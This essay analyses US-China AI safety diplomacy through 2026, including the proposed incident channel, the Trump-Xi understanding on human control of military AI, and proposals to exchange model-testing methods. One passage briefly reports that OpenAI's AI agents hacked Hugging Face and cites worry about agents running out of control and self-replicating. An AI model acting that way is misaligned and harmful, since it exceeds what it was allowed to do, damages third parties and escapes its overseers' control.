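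Neither text defines an incident. According to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the central dispute was over who decides what counts as a serious national security threat, since Beijing did not want Washington to set the threshold alone. By 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

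### Did the November round take place?

Bessent raised expectations for the next round of talks in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, was supposed to advance the dialogue.

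The presidents met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

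If Bessent described the understanding accurately, it goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report of Xi's general remark mentioned no agreement on military AI. Bessent did not say what counts as a major military action, and being "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button when the software recommends it. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

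It is unclear whether officials held the promised round. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session on AI, a list of participants or any exchange about testing. The governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the round, officials may have met without publicity, or the session may have been postponed. Xinhua had reported even a brief discussion of AI during the September trade talks, so if a session took place in November, it probably produced nothing that either government was eager to announce.

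### Mythos, the banks and Hugging Face

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) wrote that the model had "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities" and had heightened concern about AI at senior levels in both the US and China. Singer wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and urged the financial industry to prepare.

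Threats to banks are part of a Treasury secretary's responsibilities, and Bessent could take this one seriously without accepting any theory about future AI. It was also easier to raise with Beijing than a slowdown in development. Both governments want to keep criminals and terrorists from using such models, and they can say so without holding back their own companies' research.

By September Bessent was concerned about more dangers. Over the summer OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than the AI agents, and told CNBC that he wanted a common understanding with China on the main risks, including agents that run out of control. Chinese officials in Geneva had treated that danger as almost theoretical, but Bessent could now cite the Hugging Face hack as an example.

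The presidents agreed to hold talks about a month after Mythos came out, which fits this explanation, but May was also their first chance since October 2025 to agree on anything in person. Bessent's role does not show that bank security was the motive either, because he was already running the trade negotiations that the governments attached the AI talks to.

Huxiu offers another explanation, citing a CNN report that in the spring, during the conflict with Iran, American military analysts used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu infers a connection from the dates.

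The publication itself can't have caused the talks, which the governments had been planning since at least July. Two days before it appeared, Bessent had also said that the United States was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Officials could have known about the near miss for months, and it would have been a good argument for an incident channel. But no official in either country has publicly linked the near miss to the talks.

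### Beijing's interest and the thaw

Beijing had its own reasons to accept. Beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and two days earlier he had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the contrast let China present itself as the responsible power.

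Roytburg also lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week. China took part in the New York talks even though the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that chip controls were not on the agenda. Twelve days before the talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and Beijing protested but still attended.

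This may be a smaller change than it seems from 2024, when the Chinese delegation kept returning to export controls. Xi could raise chips with Trump himself a few days later, so Beijing lost little by leaving them out of one meeting. A week before the Shenzhen summit, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) still accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

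Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. That lead had become small by one measure, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Huxiu. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, the best American model scored 39 points more than the best Chinese one, enough to win about 55 percent of the time. The leaderboard doesn't measure hacking skill, but Singer expected Chinese models to match the American ones' cyber capabilities soon, and once they did, Washington could not contain the danger by supervising American companies alone.

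Relations between the governments had also improved. Bessent said in September that relations had been largely stable since the previous autumn and that he expected this to last. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the AI dialogue was part of a package that included extended tariff relief, Chinese coal purchases and a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing described such working-level arrangements as an attempt to make the new stability last beyond the leaders' personal diplomacy.

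The thaw made an agreement possible, much as it had at Woodside. Mythos better explains why the dialogue was about AI, since a wish for calm relations could have led to talks on almost any subject. The thaw had limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. At the summit Trump again opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could accept the dialogue without changing his mind about regulation because it required no new rules.

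### Singer's proposal

Singer, who convenes track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, published his case on 13 May, the day before the Beijing summit began. He argued that talks could now work because China had begun to take extreme risks seriously. His main evidence was the testing at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called the results similar to his own company's.

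Singer wanted the two governments to start with a narrow technical subject, how to test models for extreme risks. He compared this to crash tests for cars, except that a model can change after its release, as developers update it and users discover new abilities. Each side could explain how it organises "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix its weaknesses. Neither side should reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make an attack easier. He also wanted American officials to work closely with the AI companies, for their expertise and to avoid giving away secrets.

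| Singer's advice in May | What the governments did by late November |
|---|---|
| Keep the talks to extreme risks | Agreed to discuss "risks and benefits" in general |
| Start with methods of testing | Bessent expected an exchange on testing; no public sign that it happened |
| Refuse to trade chips for safety promises | Left chips out of the New York talks |
| Bring in the AI companies' expertise | Gave companies no role in the published agreement |

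### The objections

Senators did not divide by party over the talks. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the May summit that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks.

Singer's limits partly address the fear of theft. Officials can compare how they organise tests without handing over a model, and the companies were already guarding theirs. Semafor cited a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. If the distillation charges are true, Chinese companies were also copying American models without relying on diplomatic talks. But the limits would be harder to keep once discussions of testing became detailed enough to be useful.

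Blumenthal's doubt about trust applies more strongly to the incident channel, which works only if a government admits to its own accidents. A government might well hide an embarrassing one. It would have more reason to admit that its model had attacked foreign computers by mistake, because the other government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. The channel is most useful in that situation, but the other government would still have to believe the explanation.

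Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, makes an argument for talks that does not depend on trust. She told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow quotes her asking why the United States would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade an American sceptic, but it also confirms some Chinese experts' suspicion that Washington wants safety talks partly to gather intelligence. Officials who believe that will say less, so both sides will learn less about safety.

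Jeffrey Prescott made the opposite complaint from Blumenthal in Emissary, the Carnegie blog that had also published Singer. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, he argued that the two governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action, and that people might remember the summit as "a fatal blunder".

The September agreement partly supports Prescott's view. It doesn't define an incident, commit either country to testing models, or limit what either may build. In May, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the leaders could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. By that standard, they were still at the procedural stage in November. One could reply to Prescott, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues, that governments need routine contact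 before an emergency. That is a good reason to hold regular meetings, but it depends on the meetings happening, and the uncertainty over the November round makes it less convincing.

### Did the advice matter?

Bessent's November speech is the closest official policy came to Singer's advice. Both men wanted the two countries to share best practices in testing advanced models. There is no public evidence that Bessent or his staff read Singer's article, though it appeared six months before the speech. Exchanging best practices is also a common proposal in diplomacy, and Bessent had already used the phrase on CNBC in May, when discussing how to keep models away from non-state actors. Western governments had agreed at Bletchley to cooperate on testing, so the idea was available from many sources.

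Singer could not have put AI on the Beijing agenda, because his article opens by praising the administration for having done so. He didn't propose an incident channel either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for systems to share warnings of AI incidents, but they spoke on 23 September, three days after Bessent made his proposal to He Lifeng. They may have suggested the idea privately before then. But an official would hardly need an AI specialist to suggest copying the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which is more than sixty years old.

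Advisers had some access to officials. In August, Xinhua's *China, US hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reported that participants had called for exchanges on AI, trade, healthcare and food security. The Communist Party's International Department co-hosted the dialogue, so their call reached at least one part of the Chinese system. By then the presidents had already agreed to hold AI talks, which Reuters had reported were planned for September.

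Advice alone was not enough to persuade a government that didn't want to talk, even when the adviser had excellent access. The strongest evidence is that Sullivan, who had arranged the previous talks, gave his recommendation directly to the incoming team, and it had no visible effect for more than a year. The same administration then agreed to talks within weeks of the release of a model that could threaten banks, at a time when it also wanted calm relations with Beijing.

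This doesn't settle what happened in 2023. Rishi Sunak had already decided to hold a summit on AI safety, and Biden's officials wanted ways to manage competition with China, so both governments were easier to persuade than Trump's. Research also played some part in the events of 2026, because people had to test Mythos to learn what it could do. But officials seem to have responded more to evidence about the models than to evidence about Chinese opinion. Singer's argument that Beijing had become more serious about extreme risks may have been correct, but Bessent's public case for the talks did not rely on it.

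## Do the results bear out what the analysts said?

The analysts made five claims about China and AI, and the diplomacy since 2023 has tested some much harder than others. These verdicts are based on the public record up to late November 2026.

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese experts are worried | Supported | A good survey of Chinese AI researchers that found little concern |
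| Officials are willing to talk | Supported for talks in general, contradicted in 2024 for loss of control | A detailed Chinese account of how officials plan for loss of control, or a refusal to meet again |
| Early inclusion shapes China's policy | Untested, with some evidence against it | Chinese papers that trace a rule to the summits |
| Governance fails without China | Untested | An agreement among other countries that did, or did not, contain the main risks |
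| Shared fear allows practical cooperation despite rivalry | Supported for statements about weapons, untested for loss of control | A joint safety test, or a real warning through the incident channel |

The evidence that Chinese experts are worried has grown. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the seven months before. In March 2024, participants at the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, in Beijing, agreed on red lines that included AI systems copying or improving themselves. The signatories included the head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, so the worry had spread from universities to people who build commercial models. Nobody has shown how common the worry is among ordinary researchers.

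The analysts were more accurate about officials' willingness to talk than the Geneva meeting suggests. Beijing accepted invitations from Sunak, Biden and Trump. According to the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, although Washington had shown little interest. The two leaders did not discuss it in depth. But many who cited this willingness cared most about loss of control, a subject the Chinese delegation had dismissed in Geneva.

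The best evidence for early inclusion comes from the official study materials, co-edited by Xi, for the July 2024 party resolution on AI oversight. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk about Concordia's research, Ng (2024) said these materials refer approvingly to the AI safety summits, but also to the European Union's AI legislation and some American safety standards, which China had no part in drafting. Chinese experts likewise called for early warning thresholds much like those in the Seoul statement, which China had not signed. Beijing and its advisers seem to borrow useful foreign ideas whether or not China helped to write them, which weakens Garfinkel and Heim's argument about co-creators. However, Britain kept China out of half the summit, so nobody has tried their full proposal.

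The claim that governance fails without China rests on the premise that China can build systems dangerous to everyone else, which looks sound. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen summit Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, though he thought the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. The claim itself is untested because no group of countries, with or without China, has yet agreed to anything that restrains the leading developers. Sheehan now argues for a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". He writes that the most important decisions will happen inside each country, and that each can reduce risks for its own reasons whatever the other does. If he is right, governance needs China to regulate its own companies well but may not need it to sign an international agreement.

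Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration, which helps in assessing the claim about practical cooperation. Governments coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goals separately, and collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they jointly tested a model. The United States and China have coordinated on human control of nuclear weapons and, by Bessent's account, of major military actions. They have no publicly known collaboration on AI safety, though a warning through the incident channel would be a start.

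Rivalry did not prevent the coordination. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, although Washington had just tightened its chip restrictions. Whether fear of AI produced the coordination is less clear. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as wanting the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Two governments can want that out of fear of each other, even if neither is afraid of AI.

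Rivals have cooperated more closely than this before. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that block unauthorised nuclear detonations. They also point out that, although the two governments have not worked together in the same way as academics, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with Chinese co-authors since 2017 than with co-authors from any other foreign country. Analysts who spent their time among researchers saw the part of the relationship where cooperation was easiest.

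### Why did the talks produce so little?

The analysts may have misjudged Beijing, which may have seen AI safety as a convenient way to ask for relief from export controls. Mark Beall, who supports the Trump administration's approach, offers some evidence for this in an article for Townhall (2026), a conservative American website. He had met Communist Party advisers, directors of AI laboratories and security strategists to discuss the weaponisation of AI and runaway systems. They complained about export controls, then about limits on remote access to computing power, then about trade blacklists, and only then asked to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk".

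Since some of these people ran laboratories, Beall's account raises doubts about the experts as well as the diplomats. But a laboratory director who is short of chips has good reason to complain to an American visitor, and may still worry about what the laboratory is building. The charge of misjudgement also fits Tegmark and the Ditchley signatories, who had been much more hopeful, better than it fits Concordia or Sheehan. Concordia had written in 2023 that Beijing's willingness to act on extreme risks remained to be seen, and Sheehan had traced China's early rules to the control of information.

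A more charitable explanation is that the analysts described the scientists' views correctly but wrongly expected the officials who negotiate to share them. Much of the evidence for this comes from Concordia AI's 2024 report, which found China's top leaders promoting faster development and stronger security together, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The government's annual work report that March announced a programme to apply AI across the economy and did not mention artificial general intelligence or large models.

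Sullivan thought the dismissals in Geneva were sincere. He told The Times that the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that AI would soon match people at every intellectual task. Sheehan told the newspaper that some Americans suspect China's focus on practical applications is a "fake out" to hide a secret programme. But most of the insiders The Times consulted believed that Beijing meant what it told its companies.

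This explanation fits Geneva well but fits later events less well. The party's July 2024 resolution came only two months after the Geneva talks, and Ng called it one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders were concerned. That timing suggests the analysts may have been right too early. Singer wrote in May 2026 that the recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", and Sullivan told The Times that Beijing's urgency and its stake in the matter had both increased.

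Anyone whose forecast fails can say that it is "too early" and that the forecast will come true later. The claim would be stronger if its supporters named something that Chinese officials should now be ready to do, such as explaining how they would test a model for signs that it is escaping control, and gave a date. The New York talks in September 2026 could have been a first test, but neither government has disclosed whether the subject came up or how the Chinese side responded.

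The Geneva talks may also have been too badly designed to test anything. Singer holds that each side came expecting a different conversation. But Sheehan argues that dialogue often makes it "abundantly clear" whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. By his standard, seven hours should have been enough to learn something, and the four participants who spoke to The Times believed they had. Remler, who also took part, suspected that the Chinese knew more than they let on. If people on the American side couldn't agree about how much the Chinese knew, the meeting was less revealing than Sheehan would expect. And if the talks tested nothing, supporters of engagement can't count them as evidence in their favour.

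The gap between scientists and negotiators best explains what happened in 2024. It accounts for both the petitions and the dismissals without assuming that anyone lied. The gap has probably narrowed since, though the best evidence for that comes from party documents and one laboratory's tests, and very little comes from the negotiations.

### Did Chinese experts reach these worries independently?

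When Matt Clifford went to Beijing to prepare the British summit, he heard lists of risks that he told ChinaTalk were "extremely similar" to what one would find in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and whose members were discussing AI catastrophe long before most governments were. The presentation at the Beijing Academy of AI covered self-replicating AI systems and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford said he did not know enough about the history of the discussion to say how much of the resemblance was "causal".

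His hosts had probably been reading the same things as he had, since Concordia had co-hosted its safety talks that June at the academy's own conference. People who borrow a list of dangers can still be sincerely worried about them. But if both groups read the same papers, their agreement shows only that the Chinese readers found those papers convincing or useful to cite. Had Chinese researchers arrived at the same list independently, that would be some evidence that the dangers are real and that Chinese concern would last even if the topic went out of fashion abroad.

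The resemblance may also reflect whom Clifford met. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that were mainly about AI, and only two of them focused on frontier safety. Most participants in such dialogues were foreign policy or military specialists. A visitor who had joined one of the other six might well have returned with autonomous weapons at the top of the list.

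China's AI rules can be used to check the analysts' claims without depending on whom a foreigner happens to meet. In February 2024 a national standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI. Concordia AI found that the document mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as long-term risks, but contains no concrete measures against them. Its enforceable detail still concerned content, such as a rule that companies check at least 4,000 samples of training data and that 96% of them comply. Later that year the committee published a framework that, according to Ng, discussed uncontrollable AI much more fully. Ng added that it was too soon to know whether any of this would reach the final standards.

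Siddiqui and colleagues looked for agreement more systematically, by comparing 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They left out international declarations to see how each country described its priorities to its own people. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. This is better evidence than a conversation arranged for a visiting delegation. Still, the examples they put first are transparency and reliability, which would concern any regulator. They also found some of the Chinese documents through Concordia's report on AI safety. Their method can show that the two countries' concerns overlap, but not whether one country learned them from the other.

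### Is China's signature evidence of concern?

Concordia AI published its second report on 14 May 2024, the day of the Geneva talks. Its summary cites China's signature at Bletchley, a joint statement with France and the new dialogue with the United States as signs of "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". Analysts who favoured engagement had pointed to Chinese concern about AI risks as a reason to engage, and the report now used that engagement as evidence that China and the West saw the risks alike.

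Using the results to judge the analysts' claims is not always circular. The claim that Chinese officials would talk could have proved wrong, so it was fairly tested and held up when China attended the Bletchley summit and signed the declaration. The signature is much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. The more likely they were to sign without sharing the concern about AI risks, the weaker that evidence is.

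An example with made-up numbers shows how this works. In it, Beijing is sincere if it would make real sacrifices to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, and strategic if it talks about the danger only to gain status, time or chips. This is a simplification, since real governments contain both kinds of official. An observer starts by thinking Beijing is equally likely to be sincere or strategic.

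A government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration like Bletchley's, so suppose that a sincere government would sign with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability 0.8. If the observer starts out thinking Beijing is equally likely to be either, the chance that it is sincere and signs is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and the chance that it is strategic and signs is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. Once China has signed, the observer should raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 0.45 ÷ 0.85, which is about 53%.

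Next, Chinese officials dismiss loss of control in private talks. If a sincere government would do this with probability 0.3 and a strategic one with probability 0.7, the same calculation lowers the estimated probability that the government is sincere from 53% to about 33%.

| Illustrative event | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Estimate of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
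| Starting point | – | – | 50% |
| China signs a declaration | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Its officials then dismiss loss of control in private | 0.3 | 0.7 | 33% |
| It then bars its companies from releasing models that fail a test for loss of control | 0.4 | 0.1 | 66% |

Beijing has not imposed the ban in the last row. If it did, the estimate would double, because a strategic government has little reason to slow down its own companies and is therefore much less likely than a sincere one to impose such a ban. This is why acts that require a sacrifice are better evidence. A decision not to impose the ban would be weaker evidence, since many sincere governments would also hesitate, and on these numbers it would lower the estimate only from 33% to 24%.

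The most debatable inputs are the figures for the private dismissal. If a sincere government might also play down the danger to move on to chips, its probability of doing so should be higher than 0.3. At 0.6, the dismissal lowers the estimate only from 53% to 49%. If Geneva was badly designed and tested nothing, then sincere and insincere governments were about equally likely to dismiss the danger there.

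Counting China's signatures doesn't help much. The same motive probably led it to sign at Bletchley and in Paris, so the second signature should change the estimate less than the first. Even a safety rule that required sacrifices from Beijing would be poor evidence of concern if Beijing adopted it in exchange for chips, because the chips would make up for the sacrifices. This is another reason to accept Sheehan's advice against bargaining over chips.

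Statements that Chinese officials and advisers make to one another are better evidence of their views than agreements they sign abroad, because they have less reason to please foreigners. Concordia AI collected some of these statements. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, warned in party newspapers in late 2023 that artificial general intelligence could lead to human extinction. An engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called loss of control a possible existential risk, in an article mostly about other threats. But Concordia also found that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. Concordia made a stronger claim about converging views in its summary than in its chapters on Chinese policy.

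### Did China agree because it felt behind?

Clifford explained the signature differently. He told ChinaTalk in early 2024 that the summit had come at "quite a narrow moment" when China "felt very behind" and the American export controls seemed to be working. A country that believed it was ahead might see no reason to engage. He thought Chinese confidence had since recovered so quickly that Britain might not have obtained even its thin declaration if the summit had been held that May, though he wondered whether this was too pessimistic.

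His account is an alternative to the analysts'. A country that is behind may sign simply to slow the leader down, which makes it more likely that its signature is strategic and therefore even weaker evidence of concern.

Clifford's remark seemed right at first. China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024, though growing confidence is only one possible reason. Later events fit the remark poorly. China signed the Paris statement in February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Americans with the quality of its new model. It raised AI with Trump that October. In 2026, with the best Chinese models close behind the American ones on at least one measure, it agreed to a regular dialogue. At the Shenzhen summit, the leader who resisted was Trump, whose country was ahead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*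 (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

Clifford's view could be defended on the ground that China still felt behind, but if that feeling lasted until 2026, the moment was not narrow. Remler told The Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some heads of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up because they lacked computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips. The theory also can't be tested if the feeling is inferred from China's willingness to talk and then used to explain that willingness. Testing it requires separate evidence of how Chinese leaders rated their position at each date, which is hard to get from outside.

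The record better supports the view that a stronger China kept taking part but became choosier about the terms. It preferred the Paris text to the Seoul one, then founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Being ahead has not reliably deterred the United States from talks either, since Biden's officials sought them while they believed the country had a clear lead.

Clifford also hoped that getting something in writing in 2023 would give both sides a "bridge" into less certain times. There is a little evidence that it did. Concordia AI noted that China and France spoke well of the Bletchley Declaration in a joint statement in May 2024, in which China also offered to help prepare the Paris summit. The party's study materials mentioned the summits two months later. These references required nothing of Beijing, but they gave Chinese officials who wanted to pursue the subject approved text to cite.
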